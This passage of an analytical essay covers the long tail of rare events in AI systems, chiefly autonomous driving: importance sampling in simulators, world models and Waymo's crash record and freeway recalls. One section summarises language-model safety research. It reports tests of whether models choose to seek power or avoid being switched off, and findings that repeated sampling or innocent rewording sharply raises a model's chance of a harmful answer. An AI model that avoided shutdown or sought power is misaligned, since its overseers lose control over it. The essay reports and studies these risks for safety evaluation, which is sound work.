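Merging only common types does not reduce the number of encounters needed here, because the learner would have met all those types anyway. The tail becomes thinner only if the groups grow as the types get rarer, as in the last row. In that row, the effective exponent rises from 1.5 to 2, and a million encounters achieve what would otherwise take about a billion.

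The experiments don't show which row describes a driving model. Arbitrary facts belong in the first row. The ability to combine familiar objects is closer to the last, since it covers huge numbers of rare pairs at once. But the 14-point loss on strange pairs suggests that this ability is less reliable where it would save the most data.

### Familiar scenes that need a different response

The calculation also assumes that types merged together need the same response. Suppose instead that one type in ten, chosen at random, looks like its neighbours but needs a different response, as with the construction worker who holds a stop sign, and that the learner can handle each of these exceptions only after seeing it. After a million encounters, the unseen exceptions make up a tenth of 0.94%, or 0.094%, of encounters. Adding the ordinary types the learner still can't handle brings the total to about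 0.5%, instead of 0.44%.

The difference is small when a lesson covers ten types, but the 0.094% would remain even if a single lesson covered all the ordinary types. In this example, generalisation can therefore reduce by at most a factor of ten the share of encounters the learner can't handle, and further exposure doesn't raise that limit.

Exceptions may also be more dangerous than scenes that look strange. A car that detects something unfamiliar can slow down or stop, as Koopman recommends, but it has no reason to do either when it meets an exception. Models tend to treat exceptions as normal cases. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, was more likely to say "yes" when the things in the question often occur together, whether or not that was the right answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds that language models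 lean towards well-known answers in multiple-choice tests. The bias was weaker but still present in models that reason before answering, and in one family of models it did not shrink between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Training on exceptions helps, but the improvement may not carry over to exceptions of a different kind. Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of unrelated objects into ordinary photographs, which lowered CLIP's accuracy by up to 10 points when the pairing was unusual. After they trained the model on such photographs, the drop in accuracy on new ones shrank to 1 point. The same training made almost no difference on their generated pictures, which also showed unusual pairs but without the pasting.

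## Estimating and practising rare events without waiting for them

Qu and Xie produced rare cases by pasting odd objects into photographs. Engineers do something similar with driving simulators. They use them to estimate how often a rare failure would happen, which can take hundreds of millions of miles on real roads, and to train the driving software on rare situations. Testers don't need a simulator for a language model because they can run the model itself, but some of its failures are still too rare to show up in a test of practical size.

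### Making a rare event common

Suppose engineers use a simulator to estimate the chance of a particular crash, and the true chance p is one in a million per run. If they count the crashes in n runs, they will see np on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error (one standard error) is therefore about 1/√(np), so an estimate to within 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million runs.

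Nearly all of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling changes the odds in the simulator to make the rare event common, then weights the results to undo the change. Say the crash happens only when the car ahead brakes hard and another car cuts in during the same run. The two events are independent, and each happens in one run in 1,000. If the engineers raise both frequencies to one in ten, the crash happens in one run in 100.

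Each simulated crash must then count for much less than one. The weight of a run x is its probability under the natural odds, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered odds, q(x):

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The hard braking contributes a factor of (1/1,000)/(1/10), or 1/100, and the cut-in contributes another 1/100. Each crash therefore has a weight of 1/10,000. If 9,900 runs produce 99 crashes, the estimated chance of a crash is 99 × (1/10,000)/9,900, or one in a million.

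The relative error is now √((1 − h)/(nh)), where h is the one-in-100 chance of a crash under the altered odds. With n = 9,900 runs, it is 10%. The engineers still need about 100 crashes but get them about 10,000 times faster.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, describe an ideal simulator that would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every run would have a weight equal to the true crash probability, so one run would be enough to calculate it. But building this simulator requires already knowing that probability. To approximate it, they modelled drivers who cut in with more or less regard for speed, distance and time to collision. They searched eight driving styles for those most likely to cause a crash, and needed roughly 10,000 times fewer runs than plain simulation.

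The altered simulator must still be able to produce every kind of crash possible under the natural odds. Suppose pedestrians stepping into the road cause an additional crash once in 10 million runs. If the engineers leave pedestrians out, their estimate will be about 9% too low however many runs they make. If they include pedestrians but don't raise the odds of this crash, it has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in 9,900 runs. When it does appear, it typically has a weight slightly above 1, which pushes the estimate to more than 100 times the true rate. The method is still correct on average, but the engineers will almost always get an estimate that is too low, and they won't be able to tell from the results.

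### Traffic that turns dangerous at the right moment

Real traffic involves far more choices than one hard braking and one cut-in. Eight cars that each choose a manoeuvre every tenth of a second make 1,200 choices in 15 seconds, and the weight of the run is the product of 1,200 ratios. If small changes to the odds raise the mean square of each ratio from 1 to 1.01, the mean square of the product rises to 1.01^1200, or about 150,000. A few runs with enormous weights then dominate the estimate. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

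Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by changing the odds only at selected moments. The surrounding cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. A neural network determines when to raise one car's probability of making a dangerous manoeuvre, and by how much. At all other moments the ratio is exactly 1, so those moments add nothing to the spread of the weights.

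They trained this network by reinforcement learning, penalising crashes that had large weights. Most moments in traffic contain no useful information for this task, so they deleted those moments from the training record and joined up the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. Deleting the uncritical moments removed 80.5% of runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the full record made no progress, while one trained on the shortened record became good at causing crashes.

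The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain runs | Runs with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
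| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the method replaced about 47 million miles of simulated driving with about 23,000, a speed-up of 2,100. This is less than the increase in crash frequency, which was about 20,000-fold with the trained traffic. Plain simulation needs about 30 crashes for this precision. The trained traffic would have produced 30 in about 9,400 runs, but the unequal weights required roughly ten times as many runs.

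To check the estimates, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain simulations. The overall crash rate, the rates of different types of crash, the severity of crashes and the pattern of near misses all agreed with the weighted estimates. The plain simulations contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough for a reasonable check of the overall rate but too few to check the rate of each type. The trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than plain simulation.

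In the track tests, a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars that software added to what the Lincoln perceived. The numbers of plain runs for these tests can only be calculated, since nobody could drive 25 million runs to check them.

All these speed-ups are relative to plain simulation, so any errors in the simulator carry over to the method's estimates. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate will be precise but wrong. The tests also varied only the road layout and the moving objects. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would include weather, road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks, and think they could add these with enough data.

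### Why rare events teach so little

Reinforcement learning failed on the full driving record because of what Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". A neural network normally learns from a batch of examples at a time, and the training software averages the adjustments computed from each example.

If one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none. In Liu and Feng's model, the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out over the long run but add random noise to each batch. Liu and Feng prove that if a share ρ of examples is safety-critical, the variance of the average adjustment is at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be if the software ignored the ordinary examples. At one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the typical error at least a thousand times.

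The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that their adjustments are typically as large as those from critical examples. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most plausible at the start of training. Ignoring ordinary examples removes the noise but doesn't add critical examples. A billion examples still contain only about 1,000 critical ones, so developers have to find or make more. The shortage gets worse as the car improves, because it produces fewer failures to learn from.

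Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the tail is not essential to this problem. That seems right for the amount of noise, since one type of event that occurs once in a million examples is as hard to pick out as a thousand types that each occur once in a billion. But the shape still matters for coverage, as in Koopman's example of the two cars.

A common remedy for unbalanced data is to show the rare class more often during training. Liu and Feng say such methods usually cope with imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, while in driving the imbalance often exceeds a million to one. The training also needs both recordings of crashes and recordings of the car narrowly avoiding one, so that the software can compare good responses with bad ones.

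One way to collect examples of rare events is to have an expert take over when the risk rises. In a simulated test in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), training on such interventions improved how a car later handled similar hazards, including pedestrians emerging from behind an obstruction. Tesla has proposed comparing its software's decisions with those of human drivers and saving the moments when they differ, though Liu and Feng found no published details. Liu and Feng also suggest improving generalisation and making dangerous situations less frequent, for example with roadside sensors that detect what the car can't see.

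### Practising in generated scenes

Another source of rare examples is a world model, a generative model that produces what a car's sensors would record and responds to the car's actions. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's model can therefore generate scenes that its fleet has never recorded, with both camera images and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, moving the other road users or sending the car along a different route.

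Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and masters complex scenarios there long before it meets them on public roads. This is plausible, but the announcement offers sample videos instead of measurements, so it doesn't show how much better the software handles a real elephant after practising with a generated one. Carmaker Xiaomi's *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) can put tigers and horses on the road, and it scores well on a standard measure of how closely generated video resembles real video. Realistic video is useful for practice, but the score doesn't measure how well a car drives.

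*M4World* (2026) measured what generated scenes add to training. A world model learned from a few real clips to generate trucks hauling trees, and its developers added 500 generated clips, each ten seconds long, to 50,000 real ones. A detection system trained on the mixture found more of these trucks and remained about as good at detecting ordinary objects. Generated scenes can therefore help a car detect a rare object, but the car must also respond correctly.

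*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes video from a single forward-facing camera, such as a dashcam, and generates the five side and rear views that a driving model also needs. In a simulator, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 collided in 59% of the rare test scenes before further training. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives reduced this to 11%, and adding rare scenes reduced it to zero, whether the side and rear views were real or generated.

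The generated views worked about as well as real ones, although most of the improvement came from the randomly chosen drives. The test was also small. The percentages suggest about 18 test scenes, which would mean the rare scenes eliminated only two collisions. Even with no collisions in 18 independent scenes, the true collision rate could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. When the researchers also added rare scenes from Waymo's dataset, the observed rate rose to 5.6%, or one collision in 18.

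*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest of these results on moving from artificial scenes to real ones. The researchers inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car directly in the vehicle's path in more than 4,000 real driving scenes. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path had to come from the object. Ordinary detection software found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so they were easy enough to see.

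Most of the six driving models tested barely reacted. In the best result, Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe in 62% of cases with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, compared with about 98% if it had ignored the pedestrian. The Alpamayo models often mentioned an inserted pedestrian in their written reasoning but still planned to drive on. Other tests of driving models found the same gap between reasoning and action.

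Theodoridis and colleagues then briefly trained another model, ReCogDrive, on edited scenes, changing only the part that plans the path. It learned to brake hard, including in completely real scenes and for objects that were not in its training data, and its performance in ordinary scenes hardly declined. The model seems to have already been able to recognise many hazards and mainly lacked examples of how to respond. These tests covered four-second plans for recorded scenes, not actual driving.

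### Forecasting the worst of many queries

People send language models billions of queries a day, while a safety test may include only hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave over a much larger number of queries. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

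A tester can measure these probabilities even if no answer in the test was harmful, and then extrapolate the highest ones with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−s),

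where A and s are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest probabilities in the test, by fitting a straight line to ln(−ln Q) against ln n.

For example, if Q is one in a million at 100 queries and one in 10,000 at 1,000 queries, the magnitude of its logarithm has shrunk by a third. The formula predicts that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

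Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

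The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time and had larger errors on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

They also forecast how often models would choose an undesirable action, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, when given different instructions by the companies deploying them. These forecasts were closer, with an average error of 5 percentage points, though the questions were artificial and offered only two answers. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability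 would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

Relying on ten values makes a forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but they think forecasting for billions of queries would need only a little more extrapolation. This may be too optimistic, because if one query in ten million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the ten highest values will not reflect that danger.

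The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the ones people will send later. Users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but suggest updating the forecasts as new queries arrive.

### Measuring the chance of a rare answer

Measuring the probability of a rare answer by asking a model the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed by using importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

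A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight is a product of many ratios, as in traffic. In one solution, similar to the one for traffic, the unsafe version of the model writes only the beginning of the answer and the original model writes the rest, which keeps the later ratios at 1.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of containing such an answer. The researchers checked its estimates against 10,000 plain samples per question, which is too few to test its estimates of much smaller probabilities, some below one in a billion.

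A model can look much less safe when it is sampled repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Rewording can matter even more. For one question, an innocent change of wording raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

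Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the rewordings came from only 309 questions, with 25 versions of each, so almost every question must have had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wording, but not whether it can predict the effect of new subjects. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful. So far they have tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

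### Events the simulator does not contain

Importance sampling, practice in simulation and extreme value forecasts are often criticised for covering only events that the simulator or the test distribution already contains. If a simulator has no floods, making every dangerous manoeuvre a thousand times as likely will not produce one. A world model trained on general video may be able to generate a flood, but someone has to think to ask for one, and the generated water has to affect the car much as real water would.

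Engineers could estimate how much a simulator is missing by checking whether it can reproduce each encounter in a fleet's logs. If it can reproduce all of a million independent encounters, then by the rule of three, the share it can't reproduce is below three in a million, with 95% confidence. To show in this way that missing events are as rare as fatal crashes, the fleet would again have to drive hundreds of millions of miles. That standard is stricter than necessary, because most encounters missing from a simulator would not be fatal.

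When a car meets something new, engineers can add the recording to the simulator, vary the speed, light and positions, and train the whole fleet on the result. Waymo's world model can continue a recorded drive along a different route, or convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. OpenLongTail makes similar use of dashcam footage, so engineers can also train a fleet on unexpected events that happen to other drivers.

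If usable dashcam footage covered one in every 1,000 miles that Americans drive, it would provide 3.3 billion miles of exposure a year, about 16 times as much as a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Sixteen times the exposure reduces the unseen mass by three quarters if the tail exponent is 2, but by only about a fifth if it is 1.1.

The value of the variations depends on what changes between them. A thousand versions of one flooded street, with different light and traffic, may teach a car to handle flooded streets very well, but they probably won't help it with a fallen power line.

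Feeding surprises back into the simulator helps more with practice than with estimating risk. Engineers can use a scene for practice without knowing how often it occurs, but they need that rate to estimate risk. If a fleet meets a flooded street once in 100 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 per 100 million miles. Simulating more floods cannot narrow this roughly 220-fold range.

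## What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo's fleet is the closest real-world equivalent to many copies of one AI system that share what they learn. The company publishes its mileage and crash counts and must report recalls to NHTSA, so we can compare the fleet's record with the theory.

### Fifty million miles a quarter

By early 2023, Waymo had driven one million rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human driver in the car. The total reached 220.6 million by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo, and 271.3 million by the end of June. The 50.7 million miles added in that quarter are about as many as a typical American adult would drive in 4,600 years.

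At that pace, the fleet would need another 53 years to reach the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated it would take to show a 20% reduction in deaths. If its yearly mileage doubled every year, it would need just under six years. Showing a larger reduction, or a reduction in events more common than deaths, takes far fewer miles.

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the results through June 2026. Some counts are approximate because they are derived from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

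| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury, at a junction between vehicles | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Chance can't explain the difference in serious crashes. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the human drivers in the comparison, the probability of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a hundred billion billion. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the estimate is based on only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

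The figures combine many versions of the software, which is a problem if each update can change how safe the cars are. But Waymo's count of serious crashes was already about three at the end of March, when human drivers would have had 50. The cars therefore seem to have had no serious crashes in the second quarter, when human drivers would have had about eight. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only about a one-in-3,000 chance of such a quarter, so the recent software appears safer than human drivers even when judged on that quarter alone.

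The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and better software has a limited ability to prevent other drivers from hitting its cars from behind.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo chose the benchmark itself, and Koopman pointed out that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. Critics also object that Waymo picks mapped areas of cities that suit its cars, and that the human average includes drunk drivers and old vehicles.

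Waymo tries to address the first objection by using human crash rates from the same counties and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so the overall reduction depends heavily on San Francisco. If we compared the whole fleet's rate of 0.67 with the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five cities, the reduction would be 66% instead of 82%.

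The benchmark for injury crashes also includes an upward adjustment, because about 32% of such crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes. The difference in serious crashes would remain statistically significant unless the human benchmark were more than seven times too high, which is hard to believe.

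Newer vehicles don't seem to explain much of the difference either. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Separating out drunk drivers is harder, since nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk. A sober and attentive driver would be a tougher benchmark than the average one, and we can't tell from these data how Waymo would compare.

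The comparison also includes hardly any driving in snow, and its mileage data for human drivers don't distinguish day from night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving than people do late at night, when crash rates are higher, the benchmark may be unfair to Waymo.

Outside researchers can download the data behind Waymo's figures and repeat the calculations. They can check the benchmark more easily than the count of Waymo's own crashes, because they depend largely on the reports that companies must file with NHTSA for information about those crashes. NHTSA can investigate if it thinks a company's reports are inconsistent.

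### Too few miles to judge deaths

At the human rate that RAND used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. But its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes it counts can have been fatal, unless it is missing a police report.

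At least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo car without a driver. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider.

The table applies the exact Poisson count to this mileage. The last column gives the total distance at which the record would become statistically significant if nobody else died.

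| Deaths so far | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate | Total miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 275 million |
| 1 | 21% | 435 million |
| 2 | 43% | 578 million |
| 3 | 66% | 711 million |

Even with no deaths, the record would have just missed the 5% threshold. With two deaths, the estimated rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of RAND's benchmark to more than twice it. At the current pace, the cars would reach 578 million miles around the beginning of 2028. Even without another death by then, the result would count as a proper test only if someone had fixed that distance in advance.

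RAND's benchmark also doesn't suit these streets. It includes motorcyclists and fast country roads, which probably makes it too high for a city taxi. On the other hand, it counts each death once, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles, so a benchmark that counted vehicles in fatal crashes would be higher than one that counted the crashes. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in one. The two errors work in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

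Waymo has tried to estimate its effect on deaths before its cars have driven enough miles to measure it directly. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the cars would avoid many of the deaths that people cause. The simulations can't reveal deaths that the software might cause in situations most human drivers handle easily, such as a lane closed by a row of cones.

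### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. In 2026, the cars kept making the same kind of mistake on freeways.

Waymo's account of the first freeway recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

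Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June, finishing six weeks after the May incidents. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The repair did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, while the November one also included the sixth generation.

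On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesman pointed out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the ones in May. The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

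The DMV cited two incidents in particular. In one, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates them to 5 and 6 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

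### Did the repair work?

The 13 incidents in the June recall happened over 38 days, and the 11 in the November recall over 40 days. The counts are similar, but we can't tell how much the repair helped without knowing how many miles the cars drove on freeways in each period. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If the cars drove much further on freeways in the autumn, the failure rate may have fallen considerably.

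It is also unclear whether the cars failed at the same thing each time. In April they drove past signs at a ramp, in May they drove through gaps between cones, and in November one tried to get past a police car that was slowing the traffic. A human driver can apply the same lesson to all of these, which is to stay out of a road that somebody has closed, but for the software they may be several types of situation, each needing its own repair. In that case, the cars can still enter the next closed lane even if an update works as intended.

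The incidents were clearly not independent. The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days. If they had occurred at random at a constant rate, the chance of seven on a given day would have been less than one in ten million. Identical cars are likely to make the same mistake when they meet similar closures on the same day, so the 13 incidents probably provide only about as much information as a handful of independent ones. Three cars entered one closure, which suggests a shared fault, although Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated", according to Potter.

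At the autumn rate of eight incidents in 37 days, about six more would have occurred during another four-week repair if the cars had stayed on the freeway. Taking them off the freeway reduces that number to almost zero, but it also stops the fleet from gaining driverless experience of the situation it has trouble with.

Waymo used a similar measure for flooded roads in the spring. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the company had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps by 20 April, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. Avoiding a rare situation is often the quickest way to make a fleet safer, but it doesn't increase the fleet's coverage of the tail.

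### Police officers and school buses

The other recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a single collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

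It will be very hard to tell from road mileage whether that update worked. Suppose the old software would have had such a collision once in 300 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive 900 million miles without another one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. At 4 million miles a week, this would take more than four years. Waymo can test the situation much faster on a closed course or in simulation, where it can repeatedly hide the officer behind a passing truck.

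Stopped school buses are much more common, so in their case the regulator can already ask whether a repair has worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. All the affected cars had received new software by December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining occurred after Waymo reported the repair.

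| Problem | Incidents | Cars | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Numerous | Nearly 3,000 under investigation | New software | Most of the violations came afterwards |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 13, on three days | 3,871 | New software within six weeks | At least 11 more incidents in the autumn |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Still no software repair in late November |
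| Police hand signals, November 2026 | One collision | 4,488 | New software | Too early to tell |

The fleet has driven well over 100 million miles since the school-bus repair, so it had many more opportunities for violations after the repair than in the months before. The failure rate may therefore have fallen, although the repair was clearly incomplete. A large fleet meets school buses very often during term, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the main problem. Pooled experience can reveal a fault quickly, but engineers still have to find a change that corrects it in every variation.

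### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions for so long that they blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

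Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help from staff every ten hours, at random times. On average, fewer than two staff are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask for help once every ten minutes, a hundred are busy. A company that plans for independent requests will be badly short of staff when an event like this makes all its cars need help at once, even if each car handles a single junction well when the traffic lights are out.

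The 7,000 crossings gave Waymo a lot of data on dark traffic lights but only one example of a citywide blackout. More cars in San Francisco would have added crossings but not another blackout, and would probably have made the queue for help longer. Cars in other cities could still benefit, because Waymo responded with an update that gives its whole fleet, including cars in Phoenix, information about power cuts. It will take another large power cut to show whether the update is good enough.

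### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

The 24 freeway incidents in the two recalls work out to about one for every 5 million miles that the fleet drove between April and early November. A typical driver would take more than 450 years to drive 5 million miles. We can't easily say whether human drivers do better, because crash statistics leave out drivers who enter a closed lane and get out safely.

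Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November recall, so they would not have affected its injury figures even if the comparison had included freeways. The lack of injuries is only slightly reassuring, because with 95% confidence, eleven incidents without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per incident, assuming the incidents were independent.

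A failure can be frequent enough to endanger the people who work behind the cones and still barely change the fleet's overall reduction in serious crashes. If one in ten of the 24 incidents had caused a serious injury, they would have added 2.4 serious crashes to the three that the fleet had on surface streets. That would have nearly doubled the total, but the reduction relative to the 58 expected from human drivers would have fallen only from 95% to 91%.

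The DMV's complaint about construction zones can therefore be valid even though Waymo's crash rate on city streets is low. California's order is consistent with both. It keeps the cars off freeways, where the mistakes kept recurring, but lets them continue on surface streets, where strong evidence shows they reduce injuries.
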